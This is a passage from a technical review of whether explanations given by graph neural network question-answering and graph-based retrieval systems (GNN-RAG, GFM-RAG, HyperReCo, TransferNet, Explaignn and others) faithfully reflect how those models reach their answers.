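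Zhai and colleagues use models with frozen text encoders as a baseline and list fidelity scores on CommonsenseQA of 30.5 for QA-GNN and 24.5 for MHGRN. These scores match the accuracies of 30.46% and 24.45% that Aglionby and Teufel reported. The comparison therefore seems to be between the accuracy of one group of models and the self-agreement of another, so it cannot show that alignment is the more faithful method.

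Alignment also made the full models more accurate. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN gained 9.6 points to reach 80.0%, and GreaseLM gained 10.8 to reach 82.4%. Masking the text vector afterwards changed accuracy only slightly. This is surprising because in Aglionby and Teufel's experiments, no graph encoder except QA-GNN with its context node got above 43% on OpenBookQA without help from a trained text encoder. Alignment may teach the graph encoder to use facts far better than ordinary training does. Or the trained text encoder's answer may still reach the graph encoder by another route, as it did through the context node in the shuffled experiment. Testing the aligned models with graphs from other questions would help decide between these explanations.

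When two outputs agree, we also can't tell which one produced the answer. If the text vector and the graph vector both favour "office", masking the text leaves the answer unchanged, but masking the graph might too. The two separate routes to the Ohio River pose the same problem, except that here one route runs through each encoder.

Zhai and colleagues address this by removing nodes from the last graph layer. Removing a tenth of them left the original QA-GNN's accuracy roughly unchanged, while the aligned version lost about 10 points. Because this tests models after training, it is better evidence than retraining that the original QA-GNN hardly depended on many of its nodes. It also indicates that the aligned version uses its graph encoder.

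A faster fall in accuracy is taken to mean a more faithful explanation. But removing random nodes from the aligned models also lowered accuracy quickly, which means that much of the fall reflects the models' sensitivity to any missing node. Still, removing the nodes with the highest attention weights always lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so attention does help to identify nodes that matter in these models.

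### Faithful explanations compared with human ones

*Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis supervised by Teufel, builds its graphs from facts that appear in explanations of comparable questions. This raised accuracy by up to 39% over the standard way of selecting a graph. Poor graphs, rather than the graph encoder, may therefore account for some of the accuracy lost when the text encoder's route to the answer is closed.

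The thesis also compares faithful explanations from two models with minimal explanations that people built for school science questions. The average edit distance between the two, a normalised measure of how many nodes and edges must change to turn one into the other, was 0.81, so the models relied on largely different facts from those that people chose. People's agreement with each other on which facts were necessary was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some distance from any single human explanation is to be expected.

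## Graph networks as retrievers for large language models

In most of the systems described so far, one model both processes the graph and chooses the answer. Many newer systems divide this work between a graph network, which searches a knowledge graph or a collection of documents for evidence, and a large language model, which reads the evidence and writes the answer. This is a form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant text or facts and adds them to the language model's input. *UniGFM-RAG* (2026) attributes the good results of graph networks in this role largely to their ability to reason over several hops in incomplete graphs.

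The retrieved evidence is usually readable, for example a path of facts or a few documents, so a system can show it to the user as an explanation. This explanation can be unfaithful, because the graph network may have chosen a candidate for reasons unrelated to the displayed path, or the language model may have written its answer without using the path.

### Shortest paths in GNN-RAG

Mavromatis and Karypis designed GNN-RAG to answer questions from Freebase in four steps:

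1. Their earlier graph network, ReaRev, gives every node in the question's subgraph a probability of being an answer.
2. The system ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones as candidates, as long as their probabilities add up to less than 0.95.
3. A standard algorithm finds the shortest paths from the question's entities to each candidate.
4. The system writes each path as a line of text, such as "Jamaica → language_spoken → English", and gives these lines to a language model along with the question.

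They compared this method with Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a 2024 system in which a fine-tuned language model proposes sequences of relations and a program then looks them up in the graph. The table shows how often each method retrieved at least one correct answer for WebQSP questions, and the median length of the retrieved paths in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Retriever | One-hop questions, answer found (%) | One-hop, tokens | Two-hop questions, answer found (%) | Two-hop, tokens |
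|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (RoG) | 87.1 | 150 | 82.1 | 435 |
| Graph network, one layer | 83.6 | 112 | 79.8 | 2,582 |
| Graph network, three layers | 82.4 | 105 | 88.5 | 357 |

The three-layer network was better than the language model on two-hop questions and worse on one-hop questions. Mavromatis and Karypis explain that one-hop questions depend more on matching the wording of the question to the right relation, which language models do well.

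The one-layer network retrieved seven times as much text as the three-layer network on two-hop questions, probably because it spread its probability over many candidates. The algorithm in step 3 produces an equally clear path to each candidate, however weak the network's basis for including it.

Step 3 uses only the graph, the question's entities and the candidate, not ReaRev's weights, messages or intermediate probabilities. The system would therefore display the same path for a given candidate even if another network had chosen it for different reasons or it had been picked at random. By contrast, the Neural State Machine's list of likely entities at each step comes from the network's own computation.

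Mavromatis and Karypis illustrate retrieval with the question "Which language do Jamaican people speak?" and give "official language" and "language spoken" as two relations that RoG might propose. Suppose the graph has both edges from Jamaica to English. ReaRev weights a message by how well its relation matches the question, so nearly all of English's score could come from either edge. Both paths are one edge long, so the shortest-path algorithm finds both regardless, and the displayed paths can't show which relation produced the score.

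A shortest path can also replace the route that produced the network's score. Suppose a question asks who directed an actor's films, and the actor is married to one of the directors. The shortest path from the actor to that director is the marriage, even if the director's score came entirely through the films.

The algorithm sometimes finds no path. In one experiment, Mavromatis and Karypis used another program to shrink the subgraphs by removing facts that seemed irrelevant. On ComplexWebQuestions, the graph network's top answer was correct slightly more often than with the larger subgraphs (53.3% against 52.7%), but the accuracy of the full system fell from 61.3% to 55.6%. They found that some of the smaller subgraphs had split into disconnected pieces, so the algorithm found no path and the language model received no facts. ReaRev still assigns probabilities to nodes in such a subgraph,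 including nodes with no path to the question.

### Gradient paths in GFM-RAG

An explanation of the network's choice has to use information from the network itself. *GFM-RAG* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients for this. A language model first extracts facts from ordinary documents to build a knowledge graph, and a program adds "equivalent" edges between different names for the same thing. A graph network with 8 million parameters then searches the graph. Luo and colleagues trained it on 60 such graphs so that it can work on new ones without retraining.

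Each entity in the question starts with the question's vector $q$, and every other entity starts with zeros:

$$h_v^{(0)} = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } v \text{ appears in the question} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m_{u,v}^{(k)} = h_u^{(k-1)} \odot g^{(k)}(r_{u,v})$$

The function $g^{(k)}$ is a small neural network that transforms the vector of the relation's name. The graph network adds up the messages each entity receives, and a learned layer combines the sum with the entity's old vector. After six layers, the network gives every entity a relevance score between 0 and 1.

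In this design, unlike in DFGN and QA-GNN, information about the question can reach other entities only along edges. Like one layer of MHGRN, the network uses the relations along a path, and its equations don't include the entities' names. Those names make a displayed path readable, but they affect the network only indirectly, for example through the "equivalent" edges.

The system then uses the highest-scoring entities to rank documents. It gives each entity a weight of 1 divided by the number of documents that mention it, and scores each document by adding up the weights of the entities it mentions. If the highest-scoring entities include Elton John, mentioned in four documents, and Watford Football Club, mentioned in two, a document that mentions only these two gets $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$. The language model reads the top five documents. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model,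 the system gave exactly the right answer to 51.6% of HotpotQA questions, 30.2% of MuSiQue questions and 69.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions.

To explain an entity's score $p_v$, Luo and colleagues calculate how strongly it responds to a small change in each fact $s_k$ at each layer $k$:

$$\frac{\partial p_v}{\partial s_k}$$

A search then looks for the paths whose facts have the largest values. In one example, the question is which football club the singer of "Grow Some Funk of Your Own" owned. The two highest-scoring paths both run from the song to Elton John, then to his full name, and then to Watford Football Club, and differ only in the last relation. The path ending with the fact that the club named a stand after him scores 1.095, while the path ending with the fact that he owned the club scores 0.915.

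Both paths have three edges, so a shortest-path algorithm could not rank one above the other. The gradients rank the path through the stand above the path through the ownership, although the question is about ownership. If this ranking is faithful, it shows a weakness in how the network found the club, and a more plausible explanation would have hidden that weakness.

However, a gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a fact. Suppose two routes each contribute 1 to a score that cannot exceed 1. Weakening either route slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, but removing both routes lowers the score to 0.

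Luo and colleagues support their paths with two example questions. A test of faithfulness would remove the facts on the top path and check whether the score of Watford Football Club falls more than when the same number of other facts are removed. Even a faithful path would explain only part of the process, because it accounts for one entity's score, while a document's rank depends on all the high-scoring entities it mentions. The language model receives the documents but not the path.

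### Soft starting points in SAGE

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a graph network to search the memory of AI agents. One part of the system writes past conversations or documents into a graph, and the graph network retrieves evidence from it. Every entity gets some information about the question at the start. The system rates each entity by how well its name, aliases, type and description match the question, and turns the ratings into shares $p_v$ that add up to 1. The starting vector is

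$$h_v^{(0)} = p_v^{\,\eta}\, W_q\, q + W_x\, x_v$$

where $x_v$ is the entity's own vector, $\eta$ is a constant, and $W_q$ and $W_x$ are learned matrices. A gate then scales each message according to the shape of the graph, including how many neighbours the two entities have and how many they share.

This helps when the question names only part of a chain, since a search from the named entities might never reach the rest. But it makes a path harder to interpret than in GFM-RAG. An entity that starts with a large share may score highly even if no useful message reaches it. A path from the question to that entity would then describe steps that were not needed for its high score.

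Training rewards the component that writes the graph when the graph network retrieves useful evidence, so this component may learn to add edges that shorten the search. A short path might therefore reflect this training as well as the original text. Wang and colleagues describe the retrieved subgraph as providing "an interpretable retrieval path", but the results they emphasise, such as a gain of 7.4 to 9.6 points on a test of long-term memory, measure retrieval and answer quality rather than the faithfulness of that path.

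### Linking documents in HyperReCo

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperReCo*, also calculate paths from gradients, but they give the paths to the language model. Their system uses a *hypergraph*, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. The nodes are entities, and each document is an edge that joins the entities it mentions. In each of two layers, documents send messages to their entities, and the entities send messages back to all the documents that mention them. The system then scores the documents and retrieves the top five.

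To find out how document $i$ influenced the score of document $j$ through a shared entity $v$, Zhao and colleagues put a gate $\gamma$ on each message in the trained network. All gates stay at 1, so the scores don't change. They then calculate

$$g_{i \to j}(v) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \gamma_{i \to v}} + \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \gamma_{v \to j}}\right]_{\gamma = 1}$$

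where $s_j$ is the score of document $j$. The first term is the effect of the message from document $i$ to the entity, and the second is the effect of the message from the entity to document $j$. GraphMask also puts gates on messages, but it closes them and runs the network again.

The formula can credit the wrong document. The message from $v$ to $j$ combines information from every document that mentions $v$, so the second term is the same whichever document $i$ is. If document $i$ contributed nothing, the first term would be 0, but with a second term of 0.4, the formula would still give the link from $i$ to $j$ a value of 0.2.

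To choose which links to display, the system converts their values into penalties and looks for a set of links, without loops, that connects the top document to the other relevant ones with a low total penalty. This produces short, readable paths, but the display then depends partly on a preference for compact connections and not only on the strength of the links.

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the paths for 300 questions. It rated 59.2% of them as helpful for reaching the correct answer, compared with 50.6% when the system based the costs on text similarity instead of gradients. This test measures plausibility, meaning how well the paths support the right answer. Zhao and colleagues did not remove the messages on a path to check whether the document scores changed.

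### Two meanings of "faithful"

Several of these papers use "faithful" to mean something other than an accurate account of the model. The full title of *Reasoning on Graphs*, the 2024 paper by Linhao Luo and colleagues that introduced RoG, includes the phrase "faithful and interpretable". Faithfulness there concerns grounding, which requires the relation sequences that the language model proposes to correspond to paths in the knowledge graph, so that its reasoning rests on stored facts. Mavromatis and Karypis define a language model's faithfulness as how well it follows the question's instructions and uses the right information from the graph.

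Their evidence consists of two example questions from ComplexWebQuestions. Answering one of them requires the facts that a character named Gilfoyle lived in Toronto and that Toronto is the capital of Ontario. GNN-RAG retrieved both facts, while RoG retrieved only the first. The example shows that GNN-RAG gave its language model the evidence it needed, but not that the language model used the link through Toronto. Testing that would require changing the link and running the model again.

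Grounding protects users from invented facts, but a path can consist entirely of true facts and still have played no part in the answer. A model might also rely on a false fact in its input, and a faithful explanation would then have to include that fact.

The word "sufficient" also has two meanings. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs* (2026) presents a graph network that learns to retrieve subgraphs with just enough information to generate an answer. In the other sense, a sufficient subgraph preserves a model's own prediction.

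*G-Retriever* (2024) claims better explainability because it returns the retrieved subgraph to the user. The subgraph accurately shows what the system retrieved, but a graph network also feeds vectors directly into the language model's input. The user cannot read these vectors or tell from the subgraph how they affected the answer.

### Whether the language model uses the evidence

Adding retrieved paths changes what language models answer. Mavromatis and Karypis gave GNN-RAG's paths to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model that they had not trained for the task. The share of questions for which its response contained a correct answer rose from 64.4% to 85.2% on WebQSP and from 34.6% to 62.7% on ComplexWebQuestions.

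But every path ends with a candidate answer, so the model might just be reading the last entity on each line. Fine-tuning could encourage this habit. When Mavromatis and Karypis fine-tuned the same model, all the paths in its training data ended at correct answers, so it could do well by copying the last entities and ignoring the relations. Its answers can be compared with those of the graph network alone:

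| System | WebQSP, F1 | ComplexWebQuestions, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model without paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Graph network alone (ReaRev) | 70.9 | 47.8 |
| Language model with RoG's paths | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| Language model with GNN-RAG's paths | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| Language model with both sets of paths | 73.5 | 60.4 |

On WebQSP, the language model improved on the graph network by only 0.4 points, as one would expect if it mostly copied the candidates. On ComplexWebQuestions, it improved by 11.6 points, so it must have done more than copy them there. It may have used the relations to reject wrong candidates, or drawn on its own knowledge. Giving the model the candidates without the paths would help to separate these explanations, but Mavromatis and Karypis do not report this test.

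Zhao and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with HyperReCo, changing only the paths and keeping the retrieved documents and the language model the same. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Paths given to the language model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 55.0 |
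| Based on gradients, without choosing links together | 59.9 | 38.8 | 72.0 | 56.9 |
| Based on text similarity | 60.2 | 39.4 | 71.5 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 60.7 | 39.9 | 72.2 | 57.6 |

The full method raised the average by 2.6 points, so the paths do affect some answers. One example question was when Lord George Scott's father died. One retrieved document names the father, and another gives his date of death. The language model answered correctly when given a path linking the two documents, but without paths it replied that the text did not give the date.

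Paths based on text similarity, which contain no information about how the graph network scored the documents, still produced about 2 of the 2.6 points. The full method's advantage over them is 17 questions out of 3,000. The language model therefore seems to benefit mainly from seeing which documents are connected, and a path can help it without faithfully describing the retrieval.

### Removing parts of the retrieved graph

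In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's individual answers to multiple-choice medical questions depend on the retrieved graph. Their system uses no graph network. It finds the shortest paths between the entities in a question, turns them into short paragraphs and gives these to the language model. It then removes one node, one relation or one whole fact at a time and runs the model again to check whether it picks a different option.

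In one example, the question is how to classify a baby whose missing kidneys caused a shortage of amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which caused underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The retrieved path connects pulmonary hypoplasia to oligohydramnios through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn.

| Change to the path | Option chosen |
|---|---|
| None | An association |
| Middle condition removed | A sequence |
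| Relation "has risk factor" removed | A sequence |
| Whole second fact removed, including that relation | An association |

Removing one relation changed the answer, but removing the whole fact that contained it did not. This may be partly because a line with a missing relation is unlike normal input.

The system's message identifies the middle condition as the most important for answering the question. But the original answer was wrong. Doctors call this chain of effects a sequence, and the model gave the right answer only after the middle condition or its relation was removed. The message correctly identifies an influential part of the path, but a user could easily take it as evidence that the answer is right.

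Of 128 cases from a set of medical entrance exams, removing whole facts had the greatest effect in 57, removing nodes in 41 and removing relations in 30. In 37 cases from a second test, MMLU, the counts were 23, 6 and 8. These counts show which type of removal had the greatest effect in each case, but not how often the answer stayed the same after a removal, which would indicate how often the model could answer without that part of the path.

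Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply the method to questions about stories and trivia, again without a graph network. They first merge different names for the same entity, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson", because otherwise deleting one name would leave the other in place. They then remove each part $p$ of the graph in turn and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes:

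$$\text{importance}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

Here $a_0$ is the original answer, $a_p$ is the answer without part $p$, and $\text{sim}$ measures their similarity in meaning. Finally, they divide each score by the highest score for that question. This hides how much the answer depended on the graph as a whole. If the two highest scores are 0.02 and 0.01, the answer hardly changed in either case, but the scaled scores are 1 and 0.5.

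Li and colleagues report an F1 of 0.62 for removing nodes, compared with 0.54 for an earlier method that removes words from retrieved text. To calculate F1, they treated the parts most similar in meaning to the model's own answer as the truly important ones. For an answer about washing clothes, these would include the entity "Clothes". This standard works poorly for multi-hop questions. In the river question, "Galt House" has little in common with "Ohio River", so an explanation could lose points for including the link between the two facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may bias their evaluation.

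The importance scores are more informative than this F1 because they come from changing the model's input. But like the fact-removal score for HotpotQA, they don't show whether a model follows a chain, since removing the answer alone can change the output.

### Questioning the path and changing it

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, found that language models supplied with facts from knowledge graphs are often severely overconfident, even when those facts are incomplete or unreliable. They asked the model each question three times. The second time, they told it to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and the third time, that it had used the material badly. The system assigned higher confidence when the three answers agreed more often.

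This improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but the retrieved path was the same all three times. A model may change its answer because it was told it was wrong, or repeat it based on either the path or its memory.

A more direct test would change the path. In the Jamaica example, the language model could almost certainly answer correctly without the path. If the supplied path said that Jamaicans speak Dutch and the model still answered "English", it would have relied on what it learned in training, and the path would not be a faithful explanation. If it answered "Dutch", it would have used at least the end of the path. For a two-hop question, researchers would also need a test that changes only the middle link, because a model that copies the last word of each path would pass the simpler test.

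### When a graph improves retrieval

Retrieval through a graph is not always better than ordinary text search. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the three multi-hop datasets and on questions about novels and medicine from *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, a 2026 benchmark by Xiang and colleagues. The table shows the share of the necessary evidence that each method retrieved, counting only the top five documents for the multi-hop datasets. Used alone, NV-Embed-v2, a text encoder with 7 billion parameters, picks the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. HyperReCo adds its graph network to the same encoder.

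| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Novels | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 alone | 94.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| GFM-RAG | 89.6 | 57.6 | 92.4 | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| HyperReCo | 96.8 | 74.5 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 95.9 |

Text search alone did slightly better than HyperReCo on novels and medicine, and better than GFM-RAG on everything except 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both graph systems did much better than text search on that dataset, whose questions come from templates based on Wikidata facts. Its documents probably suit a graph of entities unusually well.

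Zhao and colleagues also trained HyperReCo on 6,000 questions from the three multi-hop datasets, which may explain some of its advantage on them. The graph seems to help too, since versions trained without message passing retrieved less of the evidence on all three.

The benefit also depends on the text encoder. HyperReCo's graph network added 2.4 points on HotpotQA and 5.0 on MuSiQue with NV-Embed-v2, but 12.7 and 12.2 with a much smaller encoder of 0.6 billion parameters. Entity-GCN's graph network likewise helped more with a weaker encoder.

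In HyperReCo, a document's starting vector already contains the encoder's representation of its text, and the documents most similar to the question also receive part of the question's vector before message passing begins. If the encoder alone would have ranked a HotpotQA document in the top five, a path of shared entities may describe a real connection between the documents but explain little of that document's score.

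## Models built so that the answer must follow from the explanation

In most systems described so far, information can reach the answer by a route that the explanation leaves out. A designer can try to close those routes, so that the model computes its answer only from the explanation it displays, instead of testing each explanation afterwards. One attempt, select and forget, discarded the sentences it had not selected. Another removed the text vector from QA-GNN's classifier. Some systems are designed entirely around this restriction.

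### TransferNet

Shi, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TransferNet*, describe a system for knowledge graphs in which an entity has no vector, only a score. The entity named in the question starts at 1 and all others at 0. At each step, a question encoder focuses on part of the question and gives every type of relation a score between 0 and 1. Each entity then passes its own score along its edges:

$$a_j^{(t)} = \sum_i a_i^{(t-1)}\, W_{ij}^{(t)}$$

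Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the score of entity $j$ after step $t$, and $W_{ij}^{(t)}$ is the sum of the scores of the relations that lead from $i$ to $j$. After the last step, TransferNet averages each entity's scores over the steps, weighted by its estimate of how many hops the question needs. It returns the entity with the highest average as its answer.

Suppose a small graph for the river question contains Rand Paul, Galt House, Louisville and Ohio River, in that order. Rand Paul has an edge "held event at" to the Galt House and an edge "held event in" to Louisville. The Galt House is "located in" Louisville, and both have an edge "on river" to the Ohio River. With invented scores, the first step gives "held event at" 0.8 and "held event in" 0.2:

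$$(1,\,0,\,0,\,0)\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.2&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} = (0,\,0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$$

The second step gives "on river" 0.9 and "located in" 0.1:

$$(0,\,0.8,\,0.2,\,0)\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0.9\\0&0&0&0.9\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} = (0,\,0,\,0.08,\,0.9)$$

The score of the Ohio River has one term for each path that leads to it:

$$0.9 = \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.9}_{\text{through Galt House}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 0.9}_{\text{through Louisville}} = 0.72 + 0.18$$

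The same holds for any number of steps. Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over paths, and every factor is a score that the system can display. Relation scores depend only on the question, so removing one edge leaves the weights of the others unchanged, and a reader can work out the effect without running the model again. Deleting an edge is also equivalent to setting its weight to zero. If Rand Paul's edge to the Galt House is removed, the Ohio River still scores 0.18 and is still the top answer. The path through the hotel contributes 80% of the river's original score but is not necessary, because the path through the city ends at the same river.

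After each step, TransferNet cuts any summed score above 1 back to 1. If several paths bring an entity's total to 1.4, removing a path worth 0.2 still leaves its score at 1.

The displayed path does not show why the model selected those relations for the question. The relation scores come from a recurrent network or, for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, from a fine-tuned BERT. TransferNet displays its attention over the question's words, but each word's vector already contains information from the rest of the question, as in the models that Jain and Wallace tested. The displayed path would be the same whether the scores depended on the meaning of "the hotel where" or on a learned pattern that questions beginning "on what river" usually need this pair of relations.

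The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. TransferNet correctly answered 97.5% of MetaQA's one-hop questions and 100% of its two- and three-hop questions. It scored 71.4% on WebQSP, higher than NSM without a teacher but lower than NSM with one, and 48.6% on the development questions of ComplexWebQuestions. Shi and colleagues support their claim that the model is transparent with two worked examples, but they did not test faithfulness. For the route through the graph, the model's equations are better evidence of faithfulness than a test would be.

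The equations give a weaker guarantee in the version that reads text. There an edge carries a sentence instead of a named relation, and "was published in" connects Harry Potter both to the United Kingdom and to 1997. The two edges have identical text and get identical scores, so the system cannot tell a place from a date. Shi and colleagues therefore add a *language mask*, which estimates from the question alone how suitable each entity is as an answer:

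$$m = \sigma\left(\mathrm{MLP}(q)\right) \qquad \hat{a} = m \odot a^{*}$$

The vector $a^{*}$ holds the scores from the graph, and $\hat{a}$ holds the final scores. An entity that no path reaches keeps a score of 0, but the mask can determine which of the reached entities scores highest. The mask is computed directly from the question and has a separate output for every entity, so it could learn which entities tend to be answers. Average accuracy on the text version of MetaQA was 95.8% with the mask and 62.1% without it.

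A complete explanation can also be too long to read. In *GNN2R*, Wang, Rossetto and colleagues (2023) ran TransferNet on the question of which state Saint Louis University is in. At the threshold of 0.9 set in its published code, TransferNet selected 204 relations in the first step and 225 in the second, including "spouse" in reverse with a score of 1.000. Showing only the most sensible path among these would make the explanation easier to read, but it would no longer account for the score.

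### Shrinking the graph before answering

A system that discards most of the graph and answers from the rest can show everything its final step received. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (Christmann, Roy and Weikum, 2023) describes such a system, Explaignn, which answers questions in a conversation. After asking about the novel *Angels and Demons* and its main character, a user might ask "who played him in the films?" Explaignn fills in the missing context, retrieves up to 500 snippets from Wikidata and from Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes, and builds a graph in which each snippet has an edge to every entity it mentions.

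A graph network scores the snippets and keeps the best 100. A second round reduces these to 20, and another graph network picks an entity from those, in this case Tom Hanks. This network encodes the 20 snippets again from their text, so the vectors of discarded snippets cannot influence it, as those of discarded sentences can in select and forget.

Christmann and colleagues argue that the answer is therefore causal with respect to the remaining evidence. The 20 snippets are sufficient by construction, but this does not show that each of them mattered or how the last network combined them. A fine-tuned language model also encodes each snippet together with the question, and it may add knowledge that is not in the snippets.

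Explaignn's top answer was correct for 40.6% of the test questions in ConvMix, a set of conversations, compared with 34.3% for the best earlier system. On the development questions, its accuracy was 44.2% whether it answered from all 500 snippets or from 20, but fell to 41.9% when it cut the snippets to five in three rounds.

To judge the explanations, Christmann and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,200 answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. They excluded cases in which the worker had relied on prior knowledge or found the question unclear. In the remaining 771, workers were right 76.1% of the time. The workers saw five snippets, but the main version of Explaignn answers from 20. If the five were selected from those 20, snippets that workers never saw could have affected the answer. The study measured how well snippets help people check an answer, but it had no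 control group that saw the answers alone, and it did not test whether changing a snippet would change the answer.

GNN2R returns a few facts from Freebase as its explanation. A graph network places the question and the entities in one vector space, and the entities nearest to the question become candidates. For the question "who was born in California and directed a movie starring Michael Keaton", the candidates might include Tim Burton. A search program extracts the paths between each candidate and the entities in the question, and combines them into small subgraphs. The system then rewrites each subgraph as a phrase, which might include "is the director of an entity that has the cast member Michael Keaton". A language model picks the phrase closest in meaning to the question, and the system takes the answer from that phrase's subgraph.

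GNN2R's choice of subgraph can change the answer, whereas a path in GNN-RAG only accompanies a candidate that the graph network has already chosen. Choosing among subgraphs raised GNN2R's share of correct top answers from 68.9% to 75.8% on WebQSP and from 48.8% to 53.8% on ComplexWebQuestions. But the phrases describing the subgraphs do not name the candidate or the intermediate entities, so several subgraphs can share one phrase. If another Californian had also directed Keaton, GNN2R would rank the two directors by their distance from the question in the graph network's vector space, which the reader never sees.

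Wang and colleagues measured the quality of explanations on PathQuestion (PQ) and its larger version (PQL), where the intended facts are known. The table gives the F1 between displayed and intended facts.

| System | PQ, two hops | PQ, three hops | PQL, two hops | PQL, three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| TransferNet | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GNN2R | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

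These scores measure plausibility. For a question about who Gimli's father is in *The Hobbit*, NSM produced a chain from Gimli to his species, Dwarf, and from Dwarf to Gloin, the correct answer. Wang and colleagues count this chain as wrong. But if NSM did reach its answer that way, the chain is a faithful account of a lucky guess, and replacing it with the correct "parent" fact would hide that the model had guessed. TransferNet's low scores on PQL may partly reflect wrong answers, since it answered only 55% to 62% of those questions correctly.

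Selection also has to happen before information from unselected nodes reaches the selected ones. *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about images, represented as graphs of objects. Tilli and Vu say that it predicts answers exclusively from the nodes it selects, but in their experiments it discards the other nodes only in the last of four layers. By then, the vector of a selected table may contain information about an unselected cup. The final classifier also receives the question's vector directly. People preferred the selected subgraphs to explanations from methods applied after training, which is again evidence of plausibility.

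### Making the path the output

*Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a setting called THESEUS, in which a system receives a question, a starting entity and a fixed number of steps through a knowledge graph. The system ranks up to 100 candidate paths, and its answer is the last entity on the top-ranked path.

Hernandez and colleagues adapted three existing systems to this setting by giving them BERT's encoding of the question. MINERVA and MultiHopKG choose one edge at a time, while SQUIRE generates the path as a sequence. The two datasets are Kinship, which covers 24 people in two families, and MQuAKE-ST, which uses 38,516 entities from Wikidata. The table compares the best path's edges with those of an annotated path, and the MQuAKE-ST columns cover questions with a single answer. The first two rows are reference points that ignore the question. The last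 three systems answer without returning a path.

| | Kinship, correct (%) | Kinship, edge F1 | MQuAKE-ST, correct (%) | MQuAKE-ST, edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | – | 0.128 | – | 0.034 |
| Shortest path to the right answer | – | 0.220 | – | 0.380 |
| MINERVA | 94.1 | 0.281 | 88.0 | 0.718 |
| MultiHopKG | 91.8 | 0.164 | 72.2 | 0.198 |
| SQUIRE | 40.9 | 0.389 | 60.4 | 0.462 |
| TransferNet | 89.4 | – | 52.7 | – |
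| ReaRev | 85.8 | – | 98.4 | – |
| EmbedKGQA | 94.7 | – | 56.3 | – |

On Kinship, MultiHopKG was right 92% of the time, but its paths matched the annotations only slightly better than random walks did. SQUIRE's paths matched the annotations best, but it had the fewest correct answers. Hernandez and colleagues call this agreement "path fidelity", but acknowledge that it measures agreement with reference paths and that other valid paths may exist. They list TransferNet as having no paths to compare, although its scores can be split into paths, as in the river example.

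A path in this setting accurately records where the system went, just as CogQA's record shows what it read, but it is less certain that the steps led the system to its answer. EmbedKGQA, the most accurate system on Kinship, takes no steps. It compares the question and the starting entity with every possible answer in a vector space. The path-based systems also have access to the question and to vectors for the entities, so MultiHopKG could identify an answer at the start and then take any route to it. There are many possible routes, because nearly five edges leave each person and the system takes three steps. MultiHopKG's near-random paths are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

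### How a selection can give away the answer

The same problem can affect any model that selects evidence before answering. Suppose a text has ten sentences and mentions four rivers. A selector processes the whole text but can pass only one sentence to a second network, which gives the answer. The selector picks the Ohio River as the answer. During training, the two networks could develop a code in which the first sentence stands for the Ohio River, the second for the Kentucky River, and so on. The second network then only has to detect which sentence it received, and the words in it are irrelevant.

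*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained jointly with a predictor can encode the label in its choice of features when each input has only one correct label. If there are no more labels than input features, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the label. If training also penalises large selections, it favours this kind of code. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concludes that the selected text is then only as interpretable as the selector, which is usually a black box.

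The usual tests can miss this. The coded sentence is sufficient, because the second network gives the same answer when it receives that sentence alone. It may also appear necessary, because removing it removes the code. A better test would keep the sentence selected but change its words. If the answer stays the same when the sentence names a different river, the answer did not depend on the words.

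*Have We Learned to Explain?* identifies a second failure, in which the selection omits features that determine which other features matter. Multi-hop questions depend on such features. The sentence about Rand Paul's campaign determines which hotel to look up, and the sentence about the hotel names the river. A selector that receives both sentences could pass on only the second, and the answer would then follow from an explanation that lacks the first hop.

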